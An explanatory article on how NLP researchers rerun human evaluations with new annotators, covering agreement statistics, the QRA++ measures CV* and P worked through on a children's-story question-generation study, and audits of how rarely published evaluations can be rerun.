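# Rerunning human evaluations of language systems with new annotators

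## How a human evaluation is rerun and how agreement is measured

In a human evaluation, people read the outputs of one or more language systems and judge them. A team that has built a new summariser or translator asks annotators to rate how fluent, accurate or useful its outputs are, usually alongside those of older systems, and uses the ratings to decide which system to report as better. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) generally trust human evaluation more than automatic metrics, which score a text by formula. They also use human ratings to decide which metrics are good, so a mistake in the ratings can affect later work that relies on those metrics.

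Trust in a human evaluation rests on the assumption that other people, given the same outputs and the same question, would have come to the same conclusion. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe this as a basic requirement that researchers very rarely check. Checking it means running the evaluation again with new annotators. Between 2021 and 2025, ReproGen and then ReproNLP, two linked series of shared tasks (open calls in which many teams work on a common problem), collected such reruns. Comparing the runs required care because two runs can agree in one respect and disagree badly in another.

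### One evaluation from start to finish

Yao and colleagues' *It is AI's Turn to Ask Humans a Question* (2021) presents a system that generates question-answer pairs from children's stories for use in teaching. One module picks possible answers out of a passage, a second writes a question for each, and a third ranks the pairs and keeps the best. The team compared the results with pairs from PAQ, an existing question generator that had scored higher than another rival system on an automatic metric, and with pairs that people had written for the same stories.

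Nobody can rate everything a system produces, so evaluators rate a sample. *Once Upon a Replication* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and Dinu, 2024) describes how one team did this. The team picked ten books at random, four sections from each book, and about three question-answer pairs per section from each of three sources, for a total of 361 pairs. Two annotators scored every pair, giving 722 ratings for each quality criterion. In an earlier round, all the annotators had scored the same 70 pairs to make their use of the scale more consistent.

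Annotators scored each question-answer pair on three criteria: the readability of the pair, the relevance of the question to the story, and the relevance of the answer to the question. The published definition of readability was that the pair "is in readable English grammar and words", while the column heading in the annotators' spreadsheet was "grammarly correct and clear language", with 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best. The annotators saw the story section, the question and the answer, and typed a score for each criterion into the spreadsheet. They did not know which system had produced each pair.

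The original paper reports only that there were five annotators. According to Braun (2025), in *ReproHum #0031-01*, the original team later said that four were faculty members and one was a graduate student, and that two specialized in education and three worked in NLP.

The team then averaged the readability ratings for each source and got 4.71 for the new system, 4.08 for PAQ and 4.95 for the human-written pairs. They used t-tests to check whether the differences between the new system and the other two sources were larger than random variation would produce, and both were. The team concluded that the new system's pairs are more readable than PAQ's, less readable than the human-written ones, and rated above the middle of the scale.

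Another team could have made a different choice at each of these steps. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists twenty questions for a team to answer before it collects any ratings, including how it selects outputs, what training the annotators get, what they see on the screen and how freely they can set their own pace. The questions come from a datasheet by Shimorina and Belz. Its first version, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), defines an experiment as a single design applied to a single set of comparable systems, even if annotators judge several criteria. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025), the framework now used for most comparisons of reruns, defines an experiment more narrowly, as the assessment of one set of systems on one measure. By that definition the story study contains three experiments, and a rerun can confirm the results of one without confirming the others.

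### What a rerun keeps and what it changes

Braun reran one of the three, the readability experiment, for ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 laboratories repeated selected evaluations under a common protocol. Braun used the same outputs, spreadsheet and number of annotators, and split the items between them in the same way. The new annotators were two researchers and three doctoral students, all from NLP, with no education specialists. Braun paid them with a voucher worth 25 euros, whereas the original annotators had worked unpaid. The original instructions had disappeared, so Braun wrote short new ones.

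A year earlier, Florescu and colleagues had rerun all three experiments with five undergraduates, who took part for course credit. The story study is a good test case because it has therefore been rerun twice, with different kinds of annotators.

Belz and colleagues call an experiment *repeatable* if someone else can run it again with an identical design, and an evaluation *reproducible* if it gives the same results or supports the same findings each time. A repeatable experiment can still give a different result on every run, and if an experiment cannot be repeated, nobody can learn whether its result is reproducible. The story study falls between repeatable and unrepeatable. Braun could rerun it only because the original team answered questions, and thought that a setup based on the paper alone would have looked quite different and might have given different results.

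Other authors use the words differently, sometimes with opposite meanings. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects several competing definitions and proposes borrowing the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. In metrology, repeatability and reproducibility both refer to precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements of one thing agree. Repeatability is precision when the conditions stay the same, including the person measuring, while reproducibility is precision when some conditions change. A rerun with new annotators therefore always tests reproducibility in this sense.

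Belz uses the example of an Iron Age neck ring in the British Museum, which has been weighed seven times, with results from 87.2 to 92 grams. The two readings of 92 grams appear to predate 1991, when conservators cleaned the ring and removed dirt and corrosion. The five later readings all fall between 87.2 and 88.1 grams, and they differ because of ordinary variation between scales and the people using them.

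To measure the effect of a changed condition, an experimenter first has to know how much the result varies when nothing changes, and then subtract that variation. Reruns of human evaluations almost never have this baseline. Braun's annotators gave lower scores than the original ones, and Braun offers several possible reasons: a vague criterion, a panel without education specialists, or the rerun's date of 2024, after ChatGPT had raised expectations of machine-written text. One original evaluation and one rerun can't distinguish between these explanations.

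### Why agreement inside one study is not enough

Many published evaluations report inter-annotator agreement, and readers tend to take a high figure as a sign that the result is solid. The usual statistics correct for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of items on which they agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha turns this round and counts disagreement, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, with D_o the observed and D_e the expected amount. It copes with any number of annotators, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. For both statistics 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Journals often look for at least 0.6.

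Agreement scores describe the people who took part. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, point out that these scores measure the consistency of annotators rather than the quality of the data, and they propose repeating the data collection as a separate check. Annotators in one study often share an employer, a country or a university department, and they may read a criterion the same way because they have the same habits. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, similarly notes that a homogeneous group of experts can reach high agreement while amplifying its members' shared biases.

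The clearest demonstration is a study of facial expressions rather than language. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) analysed four million judgements of expressions in videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had labelled the same clips using the same template on the same platform, so only the pool of annotators differed. To compare two pools, the paper extends kappa to a measure called cross-kappa. This pairs every annotation from one pool with every annotation of the same item from the other and measures how often the two differ. It then divides that rate by the disagreement between annotations paired without regard to item. The agreement between pools is one minus this ratio.

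For the label "sadness", agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and cross-kappa between them was 0.47, so annotators agreed with those in the other city nearly as much as with those in their own. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, which is above the customary threshold. Cross-kappa between the two cities was −0.03, about the level expected by chance. Each group had a fairly consistent idea of what contentment looks like on a face, but the two groups' ideas differed. The Kuala Lumpur data alone could not have shown this difference. These annotators judged videos of faces, and judgements of a criterion such as grammaticality in machine-written text probably vary less between cities. The same limitation still applies to text, because agreement within one pool of annotators does not measure their agreement with another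 pool.

Low agreement within a study also does not mean that a new pool would overturn the verdict. On "awe", annotators in Mexico City and Budapest barely agreed with others in their own city (0.12 in both cities), and cross-kappa was only 0.08. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two internal agreements, to measure how similar the two pools are once their internal noise is set aside. For "awe" the result was 0.69, which indicates a fairly good match between two noisy groups.

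The story study shows the same thing with text. Yao and colleagues reported alphas between 0.73 and 0.79. Neither rerun team could reproduce those values from the original ratings, and Florescu and colleagues calculated 0.43. Their own undergraduate annotators agreed far less on readability, with alphas of −0.06 for the new system, 0.05 for PAQ and −0.13 for the human-written pairs, about what chance would produce. The undergraduates' average ratings still put the three sources in the original order.

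Part of the explanation is that alpha corrects for chance agreement. When nearly every rating is a 5, chance agreement is so high that alpha can drop to zero even though annotators seldom differ. Averaging explains the rest. Each system's mean pools about 240 ratings, so many individual disagreements cancel out. And because every annotator scored pairs from all three sources, a strict annotator lowers all three averages together, which leaves their order unchanged.

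### Four kinds of result

If agreement within a study cannot show whether its results are reproducible, the original and the rerun have to be compared directly. Researchers used to describe this comparison in words, and each team set its own criteria for success. QRA++ (quantified reproducibility assessment) measures the degree of reproducibility instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and it uses different measures for different kinds of result.

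| Type | What the two runs are compared on | Measure | Readability, original against Braun |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A single score, such as one system's mean rating | CV* | 25.9 (mean of three systems) |
| II | The set of scores for all systems | Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | r = 0.99, ρ = 1.00 |
| III | Labels on individual items or stretches of text | Kappa, alpha | Not reported |
| IV | Findings about which system is better | P | 3 of 3 pairs |

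Type III reuses the agreement statistics described above, but treats each experiment as a single annotator and compares the two sets of labels. This requires the raw annotations from both runs, which the original teams cannot always supply. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), an overview of that year's shared task, contains no Type III results.

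Belz recommends reading these measures one criterion at a time. In a study of news headlines, annotators in the original evaluation and the rerun judged the same three systems on overall quality and on social and political acceptability. The acceptability scores were close, with a mean CV* of 10.5, and two of the three system pairs kept their order. For overall quality, the mean CV* was 44.8 and the ranking was completely reversed. Averaging across the two criteria gives a CV* of 27.7 and one pair in three keeping its order, which hides how much more closely the rerun reproduced the acceptability results.

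### How far the scores moved: CV*

CV* starts from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a set of measurements divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean removes the unit, so that a rating on a five-point scale and an error count can sit in the same table. With only two or three runs to go on, the ordinary formula makes results look steadier than they are, and CV* corrects for this in two places:

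CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of runs, m is the mean of their scores, and s* is the sample standard deviation s after a correction for bias, s* = s / c₄(n), where

c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For two runs c₄ is about 0.798. Convention multiplies the result by 100 and reads it as a percentage.

Scales that do not start at 0 need one more step. The lowest possible readability score is 1, so everyone gets one point for nothing, and that free point would inflate the mean and flatter the result. The remedy is to subtract it first. For the new story system, the original score of 4.71 becomes 3.71 and Braun's 3.85 becomes 2.85. Their mean is 3.28. Their standard deviation is 0.608, which the bias correction raises to about 0.762. The small-sample factor for two runs is 1.125, so

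CV* = 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 0.261, or 26.1%.

With two runs, the constants in the CV* formula multiply to 0.997, so CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. A CV* of 10, for example, means the scores differ by about a tenth of their mean. Here the scores differ by 0.86 and their mean is 3.28, so CV* is about 26.

Florescu and colleagues reported a CV* of 4.10 for the same system, but that figure comes from unshifted scores, and Braun's table lists it beside values from shifted scores. With the shift, it is 5.2. The following table gives CV* for both reruns, calculated the same way.

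| Source of the pairs | Original | Braun | CV* | Florescu and colleagues | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.1 | 4.52 | 5.2 |
| PAQ | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.9 | 4.17 | 2.9 |
| Human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.5 | 4.71 | 6.2 |

A figure of 26 is medium on the working bands that Belz and colleagues offer for human evaluations, where up to about 10 is good, 10 to about 30 is medium, and anything higher is poor. A few months earlier, *QRA++* had set the upper limit for "good" at about 12. On the current bands, Braun's rerun is medium overall, with PAQ in the poor range, while the rerun with undergraduates is good throughout. The bands reflect what reruns have tended to produce, not a theory of how much difference should worry a reader, and other fields use different thresholds. Belz cites bioscience figures of below 10 per cent for enzyme assays, 20 to 50 for tests on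 living cells, and over 300 for some virus measurements.

The two reruns give such different CV* values that it is unclear which one shows the experiment's true reproducibility. Belz therefore calculates CV* from all the runs together. For the new system, the three scores give a CV* of 16.4, and the mean over the three sources is about 17. Even these values need careful interpretation, because values from three runs are not directly comparable with values from two, and the undergraduates were a different type of annotator.

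CV* also has a weakness: because it divides by the mean, the same change in score produces a larger CV* near the bottom of a scale than near the top. In Braun's rerun, PAQ's score fell by 0.94 and the new system's by 0.86, yet their CV* values are ten points apart. If the readability scale were reversed, so that 1 was best and 5 was worst, the same judgements would give the new system shifted scores of 0.29 and 1.15, and its CV* would rise from 26 to 119. It is therefore safest to compare CV* between experiments that use similar scales and whose scores fall in similar parts of those scales. A very high value for something rare, such as an error count, may reflect a small mean as much as an unreliable procedure.

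### Whether the verdict survived: correlations and P

Most readers of an evaluation care more about whether a system beat the alternative than about whether it scored 4.7 or 3.9. Type II and Type IV measures address that comparison.

Pearson's r measures how closely the scores from the two runs fit a straight line. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ use only the order of the systems, and Kendall's W is similar to τ but handles more than two runs. None of them changes if one set of annotators is uniformly harsher. James gives this as the reason for treating correlation as a sign of association and not of agreement. Braun's rerun is close to this case, since scores fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 for all three sources and r is still 0.99.

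The correlation of 0.99 is not strong evidence that the two runs agree, because it comes from only three systems. Braun gives its p-value as 0.108, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about one time in nine even if the two runs were unrelated. With three points, r must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Spearman's ρ is coarser still, because with three systems and no ties it can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

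P is simpler. It takes every pair of systems and asks whether both runs put the same one ahead. For two runs and k systems,

P = (pairs whose score difference has the same sign in both runs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

and with more than two runs the calculation covers every pairing of runs. If there are no ties, P carries the same information as Kendall's τ, since τ = 2P − 1, but it is easier to read. In the story study there are three pairs. The new system beats PAQ, human writers beat the new system, and human writers beat PAQ, in the original and in both reruns. P is 1.

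Whether the readability experiment replicated depends on what is compared. The undergraduates gave roughly the same scores as the original annotators, but Braun's annotators did not. The systems kept their order in both reruns. Braun also checked the claims in the original text, and all of them held. The new system again differed significantly from both comparators, and its mean was again above 3, though another drop of the same size would have taken it to 2.99.

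Neither CV* nor P measures how closely a rerun reproduces the size of the gap between two systems. In the original evaluation, the gap between the new system and PAQ was 0.63 points. It was 0.71 with Braun's annotators, whose scores were much lower than the original ones, and 0.35 with the undergraduates, whose scores were close to the original. The rerun with Braun's annotators therefore came closer to the original gap, despite its worse CV*. That gap may matter most to someone deciding whether to adopt the new system.

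### What chance alone would give

P should be compared with a baseline of 0.5. A rerun that ranked systems at random would have an even chance of putting any given pair in the original order, so it would match half of all pairs on average.

A random ordering matches a complete ranking with probability 1/2 for two systems, 1/6 for three, and 1/24 for four. Many evaluations compare only three or four systems. With three, a random ordering gets at least two of the three pairs right half the time, so a P of 0.67 is not evidence that the rerun agrees with the original.

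Luck alone would thus produce a perfect 3 out of 3 in one rerun of the story study one time in six, and in both of two reruns one time in 36. But those odds treat all six orders as equally likely beforehand, and most people would have expected the human-written pairs to come first. If that was certain, each rerun tests only whether the new system beats PAQ, which would happen by luck half the time. The t-tests are stronger evidence because they draw on hundreds of ratings, while P uses only three comparisons.

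P also does not reflect the size of a difference. A system dropping from first place to last and two nearly equal systems swapping places both produce reversed pairs, while a pair with no real difference counts as a success if chance puts it in the same order twice. In the story study, the new system's answers originally scored 3.99 for relevance and PAQ's 3.90, but individual ratings varied so widely that the 0.09 difference means very little. The undergraduates gave both 3.20. When Florescu and colleagues left out one unusually harsh annotator, PAQ led by 3.42 to 3.39. The tie and the reversal both count as failures under P, though all three results can reasonably be read as showing no real difference.

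Ties can distort P even more than that. Belz and colleagues describe a rerun in which annotators looked for factual errors in scientific definitions from three systems. In the original evaluation, at least one annotator found an error in 38, 52 and 86 per cent of the systems' definitions. In the rerun, the figure was 78 per cent for all three. P is therefore 0 out of 3, the same as for a completely reversed ranking, even though the new annotators found no difference between the systems. Counting only the errors on which both annotators agreed raises P to 1 out of 3 for the same ratings.

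Which of two reruns is closer to the original evaluation can depend on the measure. Gu and colleagues had annotators compare summaries of long documents from two systems, ranking the better one 1 and the other 2. Their new system averaged 1.38 and the older one 1.57. In one rerun the averages were 1.27 and 1.33, which keeps the order. In a second they were 1.49 and 1.46, which reverses it. The first rerun therefore agrees completely with the original by P, and the second not at all, but the second is much closer by CV*, at 23 against 43.

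## Audits of whether published evaluations can be rerun at all

All of these comparisons depend on rerunning an evaluation, and that requires the outputs that the original annotators saw, the form they filled in, and some account of who they were. When the ReproHum team looked for evaluations to rerun, it had to drop most of the candidates before it could recruit any annotators.

### From 177 papers to 20

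In July 2022 Belz and colleagues searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for papers containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They limited the search to the main ACL conference and the association's journal TACL from 2018 onwards, and found 177 papers. They dropped 61, mostly because the paper did not report a new human evaluation of system outputs. They also dropped a few that had used highly specialised annotators such as doctors or had followed people over a long period, and six that would have required paying annotators more than 2,000 dollars. That left 116 papers whose evaluations an ordinary laboratory could in principle rerun.

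Fewer than 5 per cent of the 116 papers gave enough public information to rerun their evaluations, so the team emailed authors to ask for the system outputs, the interface or form, the number and type of annotators, and the total cost. Authors who did not reply got up to two more emails, sent at least a week apart, the last from a professor. If an address no longer worked, the team looked for a newer one or tried the next author.

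A companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), reports that the team received no reply about 71 papers. It received replies about 45, but for 16 of these the researchers could not send the outputs or the interface, most often because they had since left a graduate student post and nobody had kept the files. Some researchers at companies could not share theirs for business reasons. Eight exchanges stalled, and one paper described a different sort of study. The remaining 20 papers contained 28 experiments. The team had further questions about 26 of these, usually over several rounds of email, and never obtained every detail for eight experiments.

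The two papers report different success rates from the same search. The 5 per cent is the share of papers that could be rerun from public information alone. With authors' help, the share rises to "about 20%", or more exactly 17 per cent (20 of 115 papers, excluding the one misfit). The companion paper gives 13 per cent for papers with low enough barriers and enough obtainable information. It doesn't state the fraction, but 15 of 116 fits, and the team established every detail on its list for 15 papers. On that reading, 17 per cent of papers had enough information for an attempt, and 13 per cent had every detail on the list.

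Belz and colleagues then checked the 5 per cent figure on a fresh sample. They drew 20 papers at random from 631 that passed the same tests, this time including papers from EMNLP, another large NLP conference, and used only public material. They found both the outputs and the form for one paper, and one or the other for three more. One in 20 is again 5 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

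These 20 papers contained 26 experiments. For each detail, the table gives the number of these experiments in which the team could establish it, alongside the figure for the 28 experiments whose authors had helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (of 26) | Clear with authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, task, language, quality criterion | 26 | 28 |
| Total number of items | 22 | 26 |
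| Annotators per item | 19 | 28 |
| Type of annotator | 14 | 26 |
| Total number of annotators | 14 | 23 |
| Items per annotator | 13 | 24 |
| Definition of the criterion shown to annotators | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions | 3 | 23 |
| Practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Training session | 1 | 24 |

Papers nearly always describe what the annotators judged but seldom say what they were told. A detail counts as clear if a reader can tell either way, so in 25 of the 26 experiments readers could not tell whether the annotators had any training. Among the 28 experiments with authors' help, the annotators had no training in 24, and whether they had any was unknown in four. When a paper doesn't mention training, there may therefore often have been none, but someone planning a rerun still has to guess.

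### Flaws in the experiments that remained

The project chose six experiments for its first reruns, balanced for number of annotators, task difficulty, and annotators' training or expertise. While checking the original files in detail to prepare the reruns, Belz and colleagues found flaws in five of the six that made them doubt whether a rerun was worthwhile. Reiter (2024) reports in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, a summary of a journal article written with Thomson and Belz, that every paper the project had tried to rerun by January 2024 had experimental flaws.

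Any of the main kinds of flaw can change an evaluation's verdict before anyone reruns it. Script bugs are the clearest example. In some experiments the code showed crowdworkers the wrong texts, and if a text comes from another system, the rating goes to a system that did not write it. Suppose a script had swapped the new system's question-answer pairs with PAQ's in a fifth of the story study's items. Each average would have moved a fifth of the way towards the other, and the readability gap would have shrunk from 0.63 points to 0.38. Swapping the pairs in more than half of the items would have reversed the gap.

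One team meant to randomise the order of items but did it incorrectly. Annotators tire, and their standards shift as they learn what the outputs are like, so if a system's outputs always come late, its score partly reflects those changes. Another team combined judgements by picking a preferred annotator instead of averaging, so the result was one person's opinion.

Uneven workloads can have a similar effect. One paper reported that every annotator made the same number of assessments, but its files showed very different numbers. The annotator with the most assessments then has the most influence on the averages. If that person also rated more outputs from one system than from another, their strictness or leniency mainly affects the first system's scores.

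One team ran attention checks, meant to catch annotators who are not reading, on only some of its annotators. It barred those who failed from doing more work, kept the work they had already done, and could not later say what the checks had been. Decisions about whom to exclude matter most when systems' scores are close. In the story study, leaving out one undergraduate who scored harshly broke the tie on answer relevance. A team that makes these decisions after seeing the scores can unintentionally change which system wins.

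Poorly designed interfaces led annotators to enter the wrong data. Random errors add noise, which makes real differences harder to detect. An annotator who thinks 1 is the best score when it is the worst lowers the better system's score.

Some published figures differed from the actual results, making systems look better or worse than they were. A rerun could then fail even if the new annotators agreed perfectly with the old ones, because its results would be compared with incorrect figures. Conversely, a rerun that repeats a faulty item order may confirm a verdict that the order produced.

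Belz and colleagues do not name the papers concerned, to protect their authors' reputations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which published conclusions the flaws affect, or whether they reversed any. Six experiments are also too few to estimate how common such flaws are in the field.

Peer review is unlikely to catch such problems. Reiter points out that reviewers usually have no access to the code, cannot try out the interface, and have little time to check data files even when authors supply them. He cites a comparison from medicine, where John Carlisle analysed papers submitted to a journal and classed 1 per cent as worthless from reading alone, but 26 per cent when he had the detailed data. Reiter suspects that NLP would do no better, but nobody in the project has run that test. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024)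 trace many of the mistakes to steps that researchers carry out by hand. They propose defining the whole sequence of steps in advance so that software can run as much of it as is practical.

### How ReproHum changed its design

The project had planned up to three rounds. In the first, two laboratories would each repeat an experiment with new annotators, changing nothing else. If the results were close enough, later rounds would vary the number of annotators or the difficulty of the task to see how much these could change before agreement declined.

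The flaws and gaps made this plan unworkable. If the team had corrected a bug, the rerun would no longer have repeated the original study, and each study needed different corrections. Accepting incomplete information had the same drawback, since each study lacked different details. The team could have started with a pool three or four times as large, but the correspondence had already taken too much work. It also considered designing new evaluations, but worried that these would not resemble the ones NLP researchers run.

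The team settled on an approach that Belz and colleagues call "standardise-then-reproduce-twice". It standardises existing studies, corrects them where necessary, and has each one run twice. It now measures reproducibility between the two new runs instead of between a new run and the original.

Two matching runs of a corrected experiment show that the corrected procedure gives stable results. Most readers want to know whether the published verdict holds, and the matching runs are little evidence of that if the verdict came from the uncorrected procedure. However, Braun's rerun also reports the comparison with the original scores.

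### Reporting since 2022

The ReproHum search ended in mid-2022. That year the ACL conferences introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist, with questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Two audits from June 2026 cover the period since.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers from the main ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. They found 2,667 annotation tasks, counting each setup in which annotators follow one set of instructions on one set of data. These tasks include building datasets as well as evaluating systems. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details. On 41 papers that people had also coded by hand, its labels matched the labels the human coders had agreed on with an alpha of 0.61, while the human coders matched each other at 0.59. This agreement is high enough to describe broad patterns but not to judge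 single papers.

Most tasks came with a statement of what kind of people the annotators were (90 per cent) and how many items they labelled (86 per cent). Annotation guidelines were available for 34 per cent, language proficiency for 24 and training for 19. Most of the figures have improved:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (% of tasks) | 2022–2025 (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49.5 | 68.4 |
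| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5 | 63.3 |
| Annotators' education | 22.2 | 47.0 |
| Guidelines available | 20.1 | 39.8 |
| Annotator training | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Annotators per item | 68.9 | 63.2 |

It is unclear whether the checklist caused the improvement in reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that it reported. The average score was already rising before 2022, rose modestly that year, and then rose more slowly. They also found that researchers document annotation less fully when they use it to evaluate a model than when they use it to build a dataset, a gap that persists throughout the period.

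Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked only at evaluations of systems that write longer free text, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. They started from 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to contain a human evaluation of such text. Five people then coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand against 20 yes-or-no criteria. Twenty-six of the papers concerned safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

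Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 items, but the median was 7. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Of the papers, 98 per cent named the qualities being judged, 85 per cent gave the number of outputs, and 77 per cent gave the number of annotators. About half included the task guidelines, 46 per cent gave a figure for inter-annotator agreement, and 9 per cent reported a standard error, confidence interval or similar statistic. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Evaluations that reported their size typically had three annotators and 170 outputs.

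These figures are generous because the coders gave credit for any mention of a detail, however thin. The coding was also not very consistent. On five test papers, the contributing coders matched the lead authors on 81 per cent of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. A later paragraph in the paper, meant as a model for reporting a study like this one, gives these figures as 73 per cent and 0.54, evidently by mistake.

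The two audits used different criteria, so some of their results seem to conflict. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found recruitment information for 90 per cent of tasks, counting a statement that the annotators were crowdworkers, students or the paper's own authors. Mei and colleagues looked for where the team found its annotators, and 65 per cent of the papers they coded had no information about the recruitment platform. For guidelines, Kunilovskaya and colleagues required the detailed instructions or a link to them, while Mei and colleagues accepted a description in the paper.

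Neither team tried to assemble the materials for a rerun, so their results do not replace the 5 per cent estimate. The doubling in available guidelines suggests that the true rate has risen, but no one has measured by how much.

The audits also matter for LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of human annotators, because researchers increasingly check these judges against human ratings. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among studies that make this comparison.

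Researchers give a much more favourable account of their own habits. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) surveyed NLP and machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2024, with 149 respondents each time. In the later survey, 97 per cent thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, and 9 per cent were happy with how the field handles reproducibility. Yet 57 per cent agreed that others could easily recreate their work without contacting them. Two-thirds said that they always or frequently publish full details of their human evaluations, including the interface and the instructions.

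Those answers are hard to reconcile with the figure of one paper in 20. The first question covered all kinds of research, and sharing code is easier than documenting a panel of annotators. People who care about reproducibility were also more likely to answer. Even so, many authors probably believe they have published enough because they have never watched a stranger try to use it. Of the 108 respondents who had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, 36 had tried to recreate one, and 26 of those 36 had trouble getting full details of its design. (The paper's text gives the share who had tried as two-thirds, but its chart shows one-third.) Between the two surveys, answers showing awareness of reproducibility and attempts at it rose by a statistically significant amount, while answers about making one's own work easier to reproduce rose but not significantly.

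### Which studies are left to rerun

The studies that other laboratories rerun are an unusual group, because their authors answered email, had kept their files and were willing to share them. Belz and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, which limits how far we can generalize to the field from the share of rerun studies whose results hold up.

ReproHum could attempt about 17 per cent of eligible papers. Suppose that half of the verdicts in those papers hold up when rerun. The rate for all eligible papers could then be anywhere from 9 per cent, if every verdict in the remaining papers would have failed, to 91 per cent, if every one would have held up. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the papers that nobody could rerun.

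Papers that cannot be rerun would probably do worse than those that can. A team that has lost its outputs or cannot say who its annotators were has probably taken less care elsewhere, so survival rates from reruns probably overstate how reliable the field's evaluations are. The link is loose, though. A company that keeps its data private may have run an excellent evaluation, and the studies that ReproHum excluded because they cost too much or used doctors may include some of the most careful.

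Several early reruns avoided the problem of missing information because an author of the original study took part. Belz and colleagues list two such cases, by Maja Popović and Saad Mahamood. Having an original author involved probably also makes similar results more likely, since that person knows details the paper left out. In the 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues, 76 of the 82 researchers who had recreated their own work always or frequently got broadly the same results, compared with 50 of the 120 who had tried to recreate someone else's. These answers cover research of every kind, though, and people may judge their own results generously.

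## What survived in the coordinated reruns

In the reruns that laboratories reported in 2024 and 2025, new annotators ranked about three in four pairs of systems in the same order as the original annotators, compared with the one in two expected by chance. About half of the reruns reproduced a whole ranking. Earlier rounds did worse. The published verdicts are therefore informative, but any one of them could easily change with new annotators.

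### The early rounds, 2021 and 2022

ReproGen started in 2021 as an open call without a common procedure. Nine teams registered and four submitted a rerun. The other five told the organisers that cost and workload had stopped them. The overview of the results, *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021), lists the scores from both runs of each study, so readers can count pairs.

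Scores changed least for a system that writes Dutch football reports. On scales from 0 to 6, its clarity score rose from 4.64 to 5.30 in the rerun, and its fluency score rose from 4.36 to 5.14. The original team recruited people it met in a university building, while the new team asked personal contacts, who may have been more generous. The study covered only one system, so there was no ranking to confirm.

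Qader and colleagues (2018) compared descriptions of companies from six systems, plus human-written references, on four criteria. The new annotators put 45 of the 84 pairs (54 per cent) in the same order as the original annotators, barely better than chance. Twelve of the other 39 pairs were tied in one run or the other, because the overview gives scores to one decimal place. Also, only one annotator rated each output, so one person's opinion could noticeably shift a system's average. The rerun of a study of translations by Bing, Google and Amazon matched the original more closely, with 10 of 12 pairs in the same order.

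Belz and colleagues later collected the reruns published up to 2022 and found that no study kept its system ranking on every criterion. The ranking held on three individual criteria. Two were in the translation study, and the third compared only two scores, so the order had an even chance of matching by luck.

The 2022 round had five submissions, one of which dealt only with automatic metrics. In *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2022) found the best agreement when three new annotators judged how simple a rewritten sentence was, with an average CV* of 9 and a rank correlation of 0.79 across nine systems. Agreement was worst when annotators had to find errors and label them by type.

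Reruns usually lack a baseline for how much results vary when the annotators stay the same, but one of these error-labelling studies comes close to providing one. Two annotators had labelled errors in texts generated from structured data, and Huidrom and colleagues repeated the work once with the same two people and once with two new ones. The error counts differed from the original by a CV* of 34 with the same people and 39 with new people, so most of the variation appeared without any change of annotators. The comparison is imperfect because the reruns gave annotators written instructions for the first time, and nobody had recorded who originally labelled which text. Still, the result is a reason not to blame every failed rerun on new annotators.

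### The common protocol

ReproHum's partner laboratories agreed on a procedure so that they could compare their reruns. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) sets it out in full. Two laboratories rerun each experiment. Each laboratory plans a repetition as close to the original as possible, using the same outputs, and gets approval from an ethics committee. It then fills in the standard datasheet and lists the original results that it will check. Finally, it runs the experiment exactly as the datasheet describes and reports the old and new results side by side.

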